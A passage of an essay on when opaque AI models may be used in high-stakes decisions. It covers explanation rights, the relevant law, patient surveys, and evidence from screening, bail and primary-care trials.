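Both effects could have influenced the tests of Epic's second version. Wong and colleagues studied hospitals where the model was already sending alerts. Their definition of sepsis required a culture, at least two doses of antibiotics and signs of organ failure. An alert might therefore have prompted a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that later helped it count as correct. The recorded rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the hospitals introduced the model, which suggests any such effect was small, although opposite effects could have cancelled each other out. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians.

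### From an accurate model to a good decision

Even a model that stays accurate may not lead to better decisions, because people usually decide how to act on its output. Buijsman argues that writers such as London and Durán and Jongsma overlook this when they accept opaque models on the grounds that accurate models produce better results. A model's accuracy alone is weak evidence of how good the results will be when people use it. In his view, a concern for good results is itself a reason to want explanations.

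Testing a model alone measures how often it is right, but the accuracy of a person using the model also depends on how often that person accepts its right answers and corrects its wrong ones.

Buijsman cites a 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues on spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was 86% accurate. People were right 55.5% of the time without it and 53.9% with it, and when they disagreed with it, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases. These figures are hard to reconcile, because on a yes-or-no question, people who switched to such an accurate AI's answer in even a quarter of disagreements should have improved. People may have switched in the wrong cases, or the AI may have done worse on the reviews in the experiment than its general accuracy implied.

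In a study closer to ordinary work, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job candidates with help from AI. Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate made worse assessments than those whose AI was 75% accurate. They also spent less time on each candidate, apparently because the better AI made them less careful. Improving a model can therefore make the final decisions worse, at least for a while.

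This evidence shows that an accurate model does not necessarily produce good results. It is a weaker objection to London, who asks for trials that compare a model with usual care and measure the effect on patients. The results of such a trial would already reflect any doctors ignoring good advice or following bad advice. Durán and Jongsma also deny that a reliable prediction is enough to justify acting on it, though they say less about how people misuse reliable predictions.

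The further claim that explanations would improve the results has weaker support. Buijsman acknowledges that people given explanations usually do little better. He replies that they also understand the models no better, so current methods may have failed to explain anything, and the studies would then be weak evidence about the effects of real understanding. This is possible, but with this reply, disappointing results can hardly count against his view. The better evidence comes from tasks such as mazes, where an explanation makes the answer easy to check.

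The same evidence could also support giving people less control. If the AI in the hotel experiment really was right 86% of the time, the simplest way to improve the results would have been to accept its answers without asking anyone. Buijsman's argument from results applies mainly where a person makes the final decision, as the law often requires for risky uses. He has a second argument, that people need reasons in order to correct mistakes afterwards. Some mistakes are easy to diagnose from outputs alone, as when Tesla's driving software took the full moon for an orange traffic light, but others are too subtle for that. (People affected by a decision may also have a moral claim to reasons, whatever the effect on accuracy.)

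Buijsman accepts that if an opaque model leads to better results despite these difficulties, nobody can object to it on the basis of results. He expects this to be rare when people have to accept or reject a model's answers, and he prefers to use the model differently. At one health insurer, for example, software pays claims that score above a threshold and sends the rest to employees, who judge them without seeing any advice from the software. Employees cannot ignore or misuse the software's answer on the claims it pays, so its tested accuracy bears directly on the result. The insurer keeps checking a sample of those payments.

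## What is owed to people affected by an opaque model

A customer whose claim is paid by a health insurer's software has little reason to ask how it reached that decision, but a woman refused a loan by a bank has more. If the bank replies that its model did well in tests but nobody can understand how it works, she still doesn't know whether it made a mistake about her, what she could do differently, or whether the bank had an acceptable reason to refuse her. She may have a fair complaint even if the model's prediction that she would probably default is correct.

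The *Explainability Thesis* is the claim that decision-makers are often morally obliged not to base decisions about people on black-box outputs. One argument for it is based on the decision-maker's duties. A parole board must not keep a man in prison because of his race, or because a clerk mistyped his record. If the board cannot tell what a score depends on, it cannot tell whether it has met that duty in his case, however accurate the score is on average. The argument is weaker for decisions where any reason is acceptable as long as the answer is right.

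A right to explanation entitles the person affected to information, whereas the thesis restricts what a decision-maker may use. A bank that used a black box but gave applicants a good general account of its lending rules might respect the right and still violate the thesis.

### Vredenburgh's argument for a right to explanation

In 2009 Washington, D.C., set out to improve its schools and introduced a complex, proprietary model to identify poor teachers. The city used its results to help decide whom to fire, and the fired teachers could not find anyone to explain why. In *The right to explanation*, Vredenburgh argues that people in this position have a right to an explanation.

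The right protects what she calls informed self-advocacy, people's ability to tell decision-makers about their interests, hold them to account for mistakes and plan their own conduct around the rules. She thinks this ability matters most in institutions that have power over people who cannot realistically avoid them, such as courts and welfare offices. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, she holds that an interest supports a right if the interest is important and under threat, the right is necessary to protect it, and the burden the right imposes is tolerable.

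She asks for two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation states the rule and the main reasons for it. A causal explanation describes what generally brings about the result that the rule rewards. A bank could give both without describing how it calculated an applicant's score. For example, it might tell the applicant that it refuses people whose debts exceed 40% of their income because too many of them default, and that people who pay off one debt before taking on another default less often.

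General information of this kind can still reveal an error in an individual case. An Australian government program looked for welfare fraud by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earns $26,000 in six months of seasonal work and claims benefits for the other six. The program would credit her with $1,000 every fortnight, so she would seem to have been earning while she claimed benefits. Vredenburgh describes how people could correct such mistakes once campaigners had publicised the method, even without knowing how the program had handled their own case.

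Under this version of the right, Vredenburgh would usually let an institution decide with a complex, opaque algorithm and explain its decisions with simpler rules that approximate it. Rudin's objection to such approximations applies here, because the simpler rules will sometimes misdescribe the decision about a particular person. Vredenburgh accepts this, and her answer depends on the stakes. If they are high and the decision imposes a harm or withholds an entitlement, the right rules out an opaque procedure that gives people no chance to learn how to comply. If the decision hands out a benefit, a rougher explanation may be enough, as long as everyone competing for the benefit is equally well placed to use the explanation.

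She also wants people to be able to consult experts at no charge. When Indiana tried to automate welfare eligibility decisions, people got notices that read "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which document or signature was missing.

### A loan, a parole hearing and a cancer scan

The three things the refused borrower wanted to know correspond to three interests, and what would serve each one depends on the decision.

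| Interest | Refused loan | Refused parole | Cancer scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contesting an error | Learn which facts counted and correct a wrong income | Learn which facts counted and correct a wrong conviction | Have another test |
| Changing one's conduct | Pay off debts | Obey prison rules | Nothing to change |
| Being treated for acceptable reasons | No refusal because of race, or a postcode that stands in for it | No detention because of a parent's crimes | Any reliable sign of cancer is acceptable |

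The borrower may need more than one explanation to serve all three purposes. She can learn from a counterfactual explanation how much debt to pay off to get the loan, but not whether doing so would make her a safer borrower. Vredenburgh prefers causal explanations for this reason. The borrower would not learn from either kind whether the model had also counted her postcode against her.

A prisoner has more at stake but can change less. Of the three facts in the Pennsylvania parole formula, he can still affect only the number of prison rule violations. If he knows that violations count, he can try to avoid more of them. If his score depended entirely on his past, he could not improve it by behaving differently, and an explanation would only help him find errors in his record.

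Suppose that COMPAS's question about whether a defendant's parents have been in jail improves its predictions. A parole board that relied on the answer would still be keeping a man in prison partly because of something his father did. An explanation would reveal that reason but not make it acceptable. The board would have to stop using the fact, even if predictions became less accurate, and check that other answers were not acting as proxies for it.

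A scan differs from both because the patient, like the hospital, wants to know whether she has cancer. A biopsy can often settle that, whereas no test can show whether a refused borrower would have repaid. The patient also has no rule to comply with. The hospital does not wrong her by ordering a biopsy because of a faint pattern in the image that reliably indicates cancer, even if nobody knows why it does.

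If the software misses a cancer, she may not find out for years, and an explanation of the clear result would hardly help her. She depends on the hospital having tested the software on patients like her. The hospital could wrong her by using a model it knew was inaccurate for her group, or by treating the result as if it settled what she should do next. Her aims matter to the choice of treatment, as they did for Dr. Parker's patient. If the hospital used the scan to decide who got a scarce place in a treatment programme, the case would be more like the loan, because patients would be competing under a rule.

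### Human reasons and the cost of lost accuracy

Defenders of opaque models reply that people's stated reasons are often rationalisations too. This is a serious objection to any right to know what really moved the decision-maker, but Vredenburgh does not usually ask for such a right. If a board refuses parole under a published rule, the prisoner can check whether the rule applies to him and challenge the reasons for it, whatever the board members were thinking. A board that follows an opaque score finds it harder to show that it followed any published rule.

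Hidden motives are easier to detect in a pattern of decisions than in a single one. American discrimination law relies on such patterns. If an employer hires 50% of applicants from one group and 35% from another, it may have to justify its procedure, even if nobody can say why it rejected any particular person.

Another reply is that refusing to use an accurate model also harms people. Suppose a board releases 500 of 1,000 prisoners. If it follows a readable rule, 100 of those released reoffend, and if it follows an opaque model, 90 do. Because the number released is the same, ten more prisoners who would not reoffend go home under the opaque model. Those prisoners and the would-be victims could reasonably object to the readable rule, while the 500 prisoners refused release could object to the opaque model.

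The strength of the reply depends on the size of the accuracy gap, which was small between the two algorithms in the bail study. Explanations can also recover some of the lost accuracy. Suppose a readable lending rule wrongly refuses 60 good borrowers and an opaque model wrongly refuses 50. If more than ten of the 60 can use the bank's reasons to prove that it got a fact wrong, and none of the 50 can, the readable rule ends with fewer wrongful refusals. The bank would also have to count any bad borrowers who won their appeals.

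Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation, because it would be unnecessary, impossible to obtain or less effective than some alternative at securing what matters. For instance, an audit of a bank's lending might find bias sooner than letters explaining individual decisions to thousands of applicants. Karlan and Kugelberg accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare to support a right. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar policies.

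Kyle Behm's case, which Vredenburgh discusses, shows that people can use evidence to challenge a rejection without having an explanation for it. Behm applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013. Each application included a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh argues that most people without such a father would not have recognised that the test might be unfair. That is a good argument for the free experts she proposes, but it is less clear that Behm also needed an explanation, since his father complained without one.

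### Objections to prediction itself

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They call this predictive optimization, and their objection covers some models that anyone could read. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 examples and examined eight closely, including COMPAS, Upstart's lending model and the health model that predicted costs instead of illness.

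"Against Predictive Optimization" finds seven recurring flaws in systems that make decisions about people by predicting what they will do. These include predicting a proxy for the outcome that matters and using a model on a population that differs from its training data. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool for decisions before trial, has the second flaw. It was built on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions, but some of the places that use it have less than a tenth of the rate of violent reoffending found in those cases, so its risk thresholds lead courts there to detain too many people.

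Even a correct prediction may lead to a bad decision. A judge might rightly consider a defendant risky and set high bail, but high bail can itself make reoffending more likely. The judge therefore needs to know what effect each possible decision would have, whereas many automated systems are designed to solve prediction problems (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

Giving people a real chance to contest an algorithm's decisions uses up much of the time and money that automation was supposed to save. The Netherlands began using an algorithm to detect welfare fraud in 2013. Officials who relied on it wrongly accused 30,000 parents, many because of incorrect data, and left them with debts that ran to hundreds of thousands of euros. The parents had no way to correct the data, and hearing their appeals properly would have taken many caseworkers. The prime minister and his cabinet eventually resigned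 over the affair.

The other flaw is that people may respond to a rule in ways that defeat its purpose. One proposed score would have allocated kidneys by how long each patient was likely to live after a transplant. Younger patients would have had a better chance of getting a kidney, so people with kidney disease would have had less reason to look after their own kidneys. A full explanation of such a rule helps people plan their conduct, but it would make this problem worse.

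Wang and colleagues argued in an early draft that these concerns make predictive optimization presumptively illegitimate. In the version published in 2024, they argued instead that the concerns "cause it to fail on its own terms", meaning that the systems do not deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency their developers promise. The later claim is easier to test, but it is a weaker objection to a system that does deliver these benefits. In both versions, they propose making developers show that their system avoids the flaws.

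That seems a reasonable burden to place on developers. But readable models have most of the same flaws, and so do human decision-makers. A bail judge without a score still has to predict misconduct, and usually does it less accurately. The first version of Epic's sepsis model is also weak evidence that people's futures are inherently hard to predict, since the second version did better on the same patients. Software that detects cancer in a scan falls outside the definition, because the cancer is already there.

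### What the law requires

Legal rules protect people affected by opaque models in at least three ways. They may require an explanation, a human decision or a way to contest the result, but few rules require all three.

| Rule | Explanation | Human decision | Way to contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State v. Loomis* (Wisconsin) | Of the sentence, not the score | Yes | Of the facts behind the score |
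| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 (EU) | Yes | Usually, on request | Usually |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | No | Oversight only | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | Yes | No | No |
| FDA rule on clinical software (US) | To the clinician, as a condition of exemption | No | No |
| California's ban on AI-only firing | Not from the ban itself | Yes | Not from the ban itself |

Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had considered a COMPAS score whose calculation was a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016, reasoning that Loomis could check the answers and public records behind the score. Defendants in Wisconsin can therefore correct errors in that information, but they cannot find out how much an error affected their score. The court also held that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that judges must give other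 reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports that include COMPAS scores must warn judges about the tool's secrecy and limits.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. For decisions based on contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU held in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

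The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* describes the legal dispute over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The court answered much of that question in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might help. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, an authority or court has to weigh the company's interests against the person's.

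Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, stay alert to automation bias and disregard or reverse an output. It does not require a person to decide each case. Article 86 gives people seriously affected by a decision a right to an explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. It covers listed uses such as credit scoring, but generally not medical devices. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk classification, so it may be of little use before December 2027.

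In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device unless it meets several conditions. One is that a clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so need not rely mainly on the software. Another is that the software does not analyse medical images. Software that reads cancer scans is therefore a device however clear its explanations are, and its maker must show the FDA that it is safe and effective. The rule does not ban opaque software or entitle patients to an explanation. American credit law is closer to Vredenburgh's view, since lenders must give refused applicants the "principal reasons" for the refusal.

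Recent American state laws have focused on keeping people involved in decisions. In 2026, California banned firing decisions made by AI alone. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* reports that eight states passed laws that year limiting health insurers' use of AI alone to deny or reduce coverage. California also required health facilities to let clinicians use their own judgement when they use AI.

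Requiring a human to make the decision gives the people affected someone to argue with, but it does little for accuracy if the decision-maker accepts whatever the model recommends. A worker dismissed by a manager who approved an opaque recommendation might know no more about why than if the software had acted alone.

### What patients say they would accept

Most Americans want a doctor to be able to override AI's medical decisions. In a West Health-Gallup survey of 5,330 adults, 56% said they would be comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis or treatment if their doctor could override them, while only 9% would want AI to make such decisions without a doctor's review (reported in November by HealthDay, 2026). *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that patients are becoming more comfortable with clinical AI tools.

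For medical images, 53% of respondents would accept AI making a decision that a doctor could override, and 52% would accept a doctor deciding with AI's help. Only 13% would accept AI with no doctor involved. Patients apparently care more about whether a doctor can intervene than about whether the doctor or the AI decides first.

A separate survey of 1,007 clinicians found that 36% thought most of their patients would be comfortable with AI decisions that a doctor could override. That figure measures clinicians' beliefs about the majority, so it can't be compared directly with the share of patients who are comfortable, as HealthDay does when it describes a gap of 20 percentage points between doctors and patients. Since the true majority is small, many clinicians could have been wrong about it while misjudging their patients only slightly.

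Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) found a similar preference among 3,488 adults in June. For analysing scans, 60% were open to AI if a human did a final review, 6% were open to AI alone and 26% rejected it altogether. For diagnosis, the figures were 47%, 3% and 41%. Yet 60% of the same people were uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment. Their answers seem to depend a good deal on whether the question mentions a human reviewer.

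Patients also want to know when AI is involved. In Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), 81% wanted their provider to tell them if AI analysed their scans, and 63% wanted more say over its use. Only 16% said a provider had ever used AI in their care, while 46% were unsure. Someone who does not know that a model analysed her scan cannot ask how well it works for patients like her, and telling her would take the hospital very little effort.

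These answers show what people are comfortable with, which may differ from what a hospital owes them. Respondents may assume that a doctor's override makes a diagnosis safer, although overrides can make it less accurate. Wadley's *The algorithm will see you now* describes a study in which American adults were more likely to choose medical AI if a clinician was present, and also if the AI performed better. Some patients might therefore give up the override if they learned that it would make their diagnosis less accurate.

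## Criteria for using an opaque model when the stakes are high

A hospital considering an opaque model should compare it with the best available alternative, such as its own doctors, a readable formula or the two together. The hospital needs to know which option's mistakes do the least harm in total. The model's mistakes are not in themselves a reason to reject it, because every alternative makes mistakes too.

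Suppose 10,000 people come for screening and 100 of them are ill. The opaque model misses 10 of the ill people and raises 495 false alarms, while the best alternative misses 20 and raises 297. To add up the two kinds of error, the hospital has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. If that number is *k*, then

loss = *k* × misses + false alarms.

| | Misses | False alarms | Loss if *k* = 50 | Loss if *k* = 10 |
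|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque model | 10 | 495 | 995 | 595 |
| Best alternative | 20 | 297 | 1,297 | 497 |
| Opaque model at a new hospital | 25 | 495 | 1,745 | 745 |

The model is the better choice if a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, but the alternative is better if a miss is only as bad as 10. The losses are equal when 10*k* + 495 = 20*k* + 297, so the choice flips at *k* = 19.8. Two doctors who put *k* at 30 and at 100 can therefore agree to use the model without settling which of them is right. (If *k* is below about 3.7, screening nobody does the least harm, because finding 80 ill people is not worth the alternative's 297 false alarms.)

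The bottom row of the table shows why local testing matters. At the new hospital, the model misses 25 of the 100 ill people. If the alternative performs as before, the model makes more errors of both kinds than the alternative does, so it is the worse choice whatever *k* is. The hospital should test the alternative on its own patients too, because the alternative might also do worse there.

A local test needs enough ill people to be informative. With *k* at 50, the model keeps its advantage as long as it misses no more than 16% of ill people. But a model that misses 10% in the long run will, by chance, miss about 4 to 16 of a given 100. A test with 100 ill people would probably detect a model that misses 25%, but it could not reliably distinguish a model that misses 10% from one that misses 16%. With 1,000 ill people, perhaps from old records, the margin of error shrinks to about two percentage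 points either way.

### Seven questions

The loss calculation is valid only if the hospital has counted the right errors in the right people. It also leaves out harms that are hard to count, such as having no way to contest a mistake. The following questions address both problems.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the model predict the thing that matters? | A comparison of its scores with a direct measure, such as illness instead of cost |
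| Has anyone tested it on people like these? | Its errors on recent local cases, counted separately for each large group |
| Does using it improve outcomes? | A randomised trial that compares people using the model with current practice |
| Can people see its errors and reverse them? | Records of how often and how soon the truth emerges after each kind of decision, and of what staff can still undo |
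| Is a comparably accurate interpretable model available? | A serious attempt to build one, with both models' losses compared on the same cases |
| Can the people affected appeal? | How many know about the model, how long appeals take and how often they succeed |
| Can someone monitor the model and withdraw it? | A named person with the authority to do so, an error limit set in advance and a fallback that staff can still operate |

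Strength on some criteria can make up for weakness on others. A hospital might reasonably try a model without an outcome trial if a follow-up test quickly exposes the model's errors and doctors can undo them. But monitoring cannot make up for predicting the wrong thing. The algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their illnesses would have passed any check of its cost predictions.

Whether to use an interpretable model depends partly on how much accuracy would be lost. Suppose the alternative in the first table is a formula that anyone can read. With *k* at 50, choosing it adds 302 to the loss, equivalent to missing about six more ill people in every 10,000 screened. A hospital might accept that if doctors reading the formula are likely to find a dangerous fault, like the asthma pattern in the pneumonia records, but it should at least know how much harm it is accepting.

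### Two other sets of rules

The materials scientist Elizabeth Holm proposed simpler rules in 2019. She would accept a black box if a wrong answer does little harm compared with the value of a right one, if the black box gives the best results available, or if its output gives people ideas to investigate. Her standard example of the first situation is targeted advertising. For the last, she describes a system that researchers trained to detect diabetic eye disease. Researchers found that such a system could also tell men's retinas from women's, a difference nobody had noticed, and began to look for its cause.

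When the stakes are high, errors are rarely minor, and using a model to suggest ideas for investigation does not in itself decide anyone's case. That leaves Holm's rule about best results, which amounts to choosing the option with the smallest loss. She warns that the rule assumes the user can estimate the losses and define "best", and that a biased model, or one used outside its training data, may cause hidden losses. Most of the seven questions check those assumptions. The question about appeals goes further, because a model could give the best results on average and still leave someone with no remedy for a wrong prediction.

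Rodu and Baiocchi (2020), in *When black box algorithms are (not) appropriate*, offer a stricter list. They would rely on a black box's record only if the problem has four features:

- *Measurement*: people can compare its predictions with what later happens.
- *Adaptability*: they can correct the model quickly enough for the correction to be useful.
- *Resilience*: they can tolerate the errors that build up in the meantime.
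- *Agnosis*: they can accept a model that may conflict with their beliefs about the subject or about what is right.

If any of these is missing, Rodu and Baiocchi want a model whose workings people can examine before anyone uses it.

Their list shows that whether to use an opaque model can depend on whom one asks. Their example is software that identifies which people with mild symptoms need further care. A health administrator can count the outcomes of thousands of patients and improve the software, but a patient gets one prediction about her own illness, and a later correction will not help her.

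The list's weakness is that it does not compare the black box with the alternatives. If a problem lacks one of the four features and the only readable model misses twice as many ill people, insisting on the readable model could do more harm. Rodu and Baiocchi partly allow for this by suggesting that a problem can have the features to varying degrees. Pew Research Center, for instance, had software label 44,792 Facebook posts by members of Congress after researchers had labelled about 500 by hand, and checked only a few of the results. That was acceptable because mistakes would have hurt nobody. People should check more of the output as the possible harm grows, and all of it in the gravest cases.

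### Why outcome trials count for more than accuracy tests

A correct prediction helps a patient only if several other things also go right. Suppose an AI tool corrects the diagnosis of 10% of patients, doctors accept half of the corrections, half of those change the treatment, and a fifth of the changes prevent the treatment from failing. The tool then helps 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 of all patients, or 5 in 1,000. An accuracy test measures only the 10%, while an outcome trial measures the final result, including any harm the tool does.

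The Swedish MASAI trial of AI in breast cancer screening (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, but were instructed to read the images before switching on the marks that highlighted suspicious areas. They made every decision about whether to recall a woman.

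The table combines their results with the follow-up by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
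| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers with only seven more false alarms and 44% fewer readings. It would be the better choice under the loss formula at almost any value of *k*. But the number of cancers found is a proxy for the benefit to patients, because screening also finds some cancers that would never have made the woman ill, and treating those does harm.

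Interval cancers are a better measure, since they include the cancers that screening missed. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to count AI as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20%, and they narrowly did. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) describes the result as a 12% reduction, but the data are also consistent with an increase of up to 18%.

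Most of the 76 additional cancers that the AI helped to find were probably slower-growing. If all of them would otherwise have been diagnosed within two years, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers. It had about 11 fewer, and even the favourable end of the confidence interval corresponds to only about 33 fewer. Finding slower-growing cancers early might save lives or lead to needless treatment. We can't tell which from the higher sensitivity, because finding harmless cancers also raises sensitivity.

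Hernström and colleagues report two reassuring results. The AI group had no more of the lowest-grade *in situ* cancers (those that have not spread into surrounding tissue), which are among the least likely to cause harm. It also had 21 more invasive cancers of the types that tend to be more aggressive. But Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

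Even with these gaps, the trial provides evidence about the main danger of removing the second radiologist, which was that the remaining one would see a low score and look less carefully. A test of the software on old scans could not have done this. If radiologists did look less carefully, it did not noticeably increase the number of cancers missed.

### Better diagnoses without clearly better outcomes

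A trial in Kenya had less encouraging results. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics run by Penda Health. Clinical officers, who train for a three-year diploma, provide much of Kenya's primary care. About half of the 103, chosen at random, had AI Consult, a tool in which the language model GPT-4o read their notes during the visit and offered advice without being asked.

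Experts reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. The odds that they judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high in the AI group as in the other group (confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36), and the result for treatment plans was similar. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher.

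The adjustment reverses the direction of the result, probably because the proportion of patients in each group varied widely between clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other group, while a second clinic had 90 and 585. Comparing the raw percentages therefore partly means comparing one clinic's patients with another's.

An earlier study of the tool at Penda, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), had seemed more promising. It found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, and estimated that the tool could prevent treatment errors in 29,000 of Penda's visits a year. From these results alone, one might have expected a clear drop in treatment failures.

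The trial may have failed to find a reduction in treatment failures because few treatments failed in either group, which left little to prevent, and because it had too few patients. The best estimate is that the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer failures to one more. Even a simple trial would need roughly 11,000 patients in each group to reliably detect a fall from 20 failures per 1,000 to 15, and this one had fewer than half that many.

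Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. Reviewers examined 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious kind of alert, and judged its advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them. Clinicians followed it fully in only 20% and partly in another 57%. The reviewers considered the clinicians' response justified in just 28%.

The improvement in diagnosis may also be smaller than it looks. The experts judged clinicians' notes, and a tool that prompts fuller notes can make the same diagnosis look better supported. When the researchers checked particular tasks, such as diagnosing high blood pressure or malnutrition and prescribing antibiotics correctly, they found no clear improvement.

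The tool may still be useful. One clinician, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that it helped her catch an illness in a child who would otherwise have gone home. She may well be right, since a tool can help a few patients a great deal without changing the average enough for a trial to detect. The tool cost about four cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. A clinic could reasonably use the tool on those grounds, as long as the clinic kept watching for harms too rare for the trial to have found.

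Outcome trials also take so long that the model may be out of date before the results appear. MASAI began in 2021 and published its follow-up in 2026, and newer models have already surpassed GPT-4o. A hospital can check whether a new version makes fewer errors on the same cases. But people may use the new version differently, as the recruiters with the more accurate AI did, so the hospital would still need to monitor the decisions people make with it.

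### Breast screening

In a screening programme like Sweden's, the model should determine how many radiologists read each scan and help them choose whom to recall, but a radiologist should make the final decision. An outcome trial supports this arrangement, and a biopsy can confirm the cancers the model is meant to detect. Nobody has an equally accurate model for images that a person can read in full. Further tests usually reveal a false alarm, but a missed cancer may take years to appear, which is a reason to keep counting interval cancers after the trial.

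MASAI does not support removing radiologists altogether, because at least one radiologist read every scan. A programme would need another trial before letting software alone clear the low-risk scans. MASAI also does not show how AI would compare with a single radiologist, which is the relevant alternative in countries where only one normally reads each scan.

Other programmes cannot assume they would get the same results. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, notes that the trial covered only one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, that its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and that it did not record ethnicity. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* also reports that the benefits depend on the tool and how a programme uses it.

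Results from Denmark and Germany are promising, though. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that with AI, detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings and false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In a German study of 463,094 women, screening with AI detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.7 without it, and led to slightly fewer recalls. Neither study assigned women at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gain.

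The ability to withdraw the model may be the hardest criterion to meet in the long run. In MASAI, the software failed to analyse 342 examinations, and radiologists read them in the usual way. This was easy because the programme still had enough radiologists for double reading. If a programme cut its staff to match the lower workload and then had to switch the software off, it would need about 80% more readings. It should therefore keep some spare capacity or have an agreement to borrow it.

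### Pretrial release

Judges deciding on pretrial release should consult a published points score rather than an opaque model. In the bail study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, a machine-learning model did only slightly better than a simple points system, which did better than most judges. That small gain is a weak reason to jail people based on a calculation that neither they nor their lawyers can examine.

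Rodu and Baiocchi reach a similar conclusion by imagining three companies competing to sell a court a tool for predicting reoffending. Company A has the most accurate model, but it is too complex for anyone to follow. Company B's model is less accurate and secret. Company C's is the least accurate, but it is a linear regression that the company will publish. They think the court probably has to disqualify company A, because people affected by the tool have strong moral views about how it may reach its predictions and cannot check whether it respects those views. This argument is persuasive if the difference in accuracy is small, as it was in the bail study. But if company A's model would let a court free many more people without increasing crime, those people would have a strong complaint against the court for choosing company C.

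Bail decisions also meet several of the other criteria poorly. Rearrest is an imperfect measure of crime because it depends partly on where the police patrol. A court cannot give back the weeks a person spends in jail by mistake. And if the court detains everyone with a high score, nobody can find out which of them would have committed no crime if released.

That last problem affects only detention. When a court releases a defendant, it later learns whether he came back for trial and whether the police arrested him again. A court could therefore release everyone whose published score is below a cutoff, and require a judge to hold a hearing and give reasons before detaining anyone else. This rule would stop judges from jailing low-scoring defendants, as some judges did in the bail study. Some of those judges may have had good reasons, and the study only estimated what would have happened if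 they had followed the algorithm, so the court should try the rule on randomly chosen days and compare the results with those from other days before adopting it.

### A general medical chatbot

A general medical chatbot should give advice but not decide whether someone goes without care. People ask such a chatbot about everything from a rash to chest pain, so no single test can show that it is reliable. It may never receive data on what happened to the people it advised. Its developer may also replace the underlying model at any time, and tests of the old version might be weak evidence of the new one's reliability.

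The Kenyan trial is only indirect evidence about patients who use a chatbot alone. In the trial, a trained clinician examined the patient, wrote the notes given to the model and could reject its advice. A patient at home may leave out a crucial symptom and is less likely to recognise bad advice.

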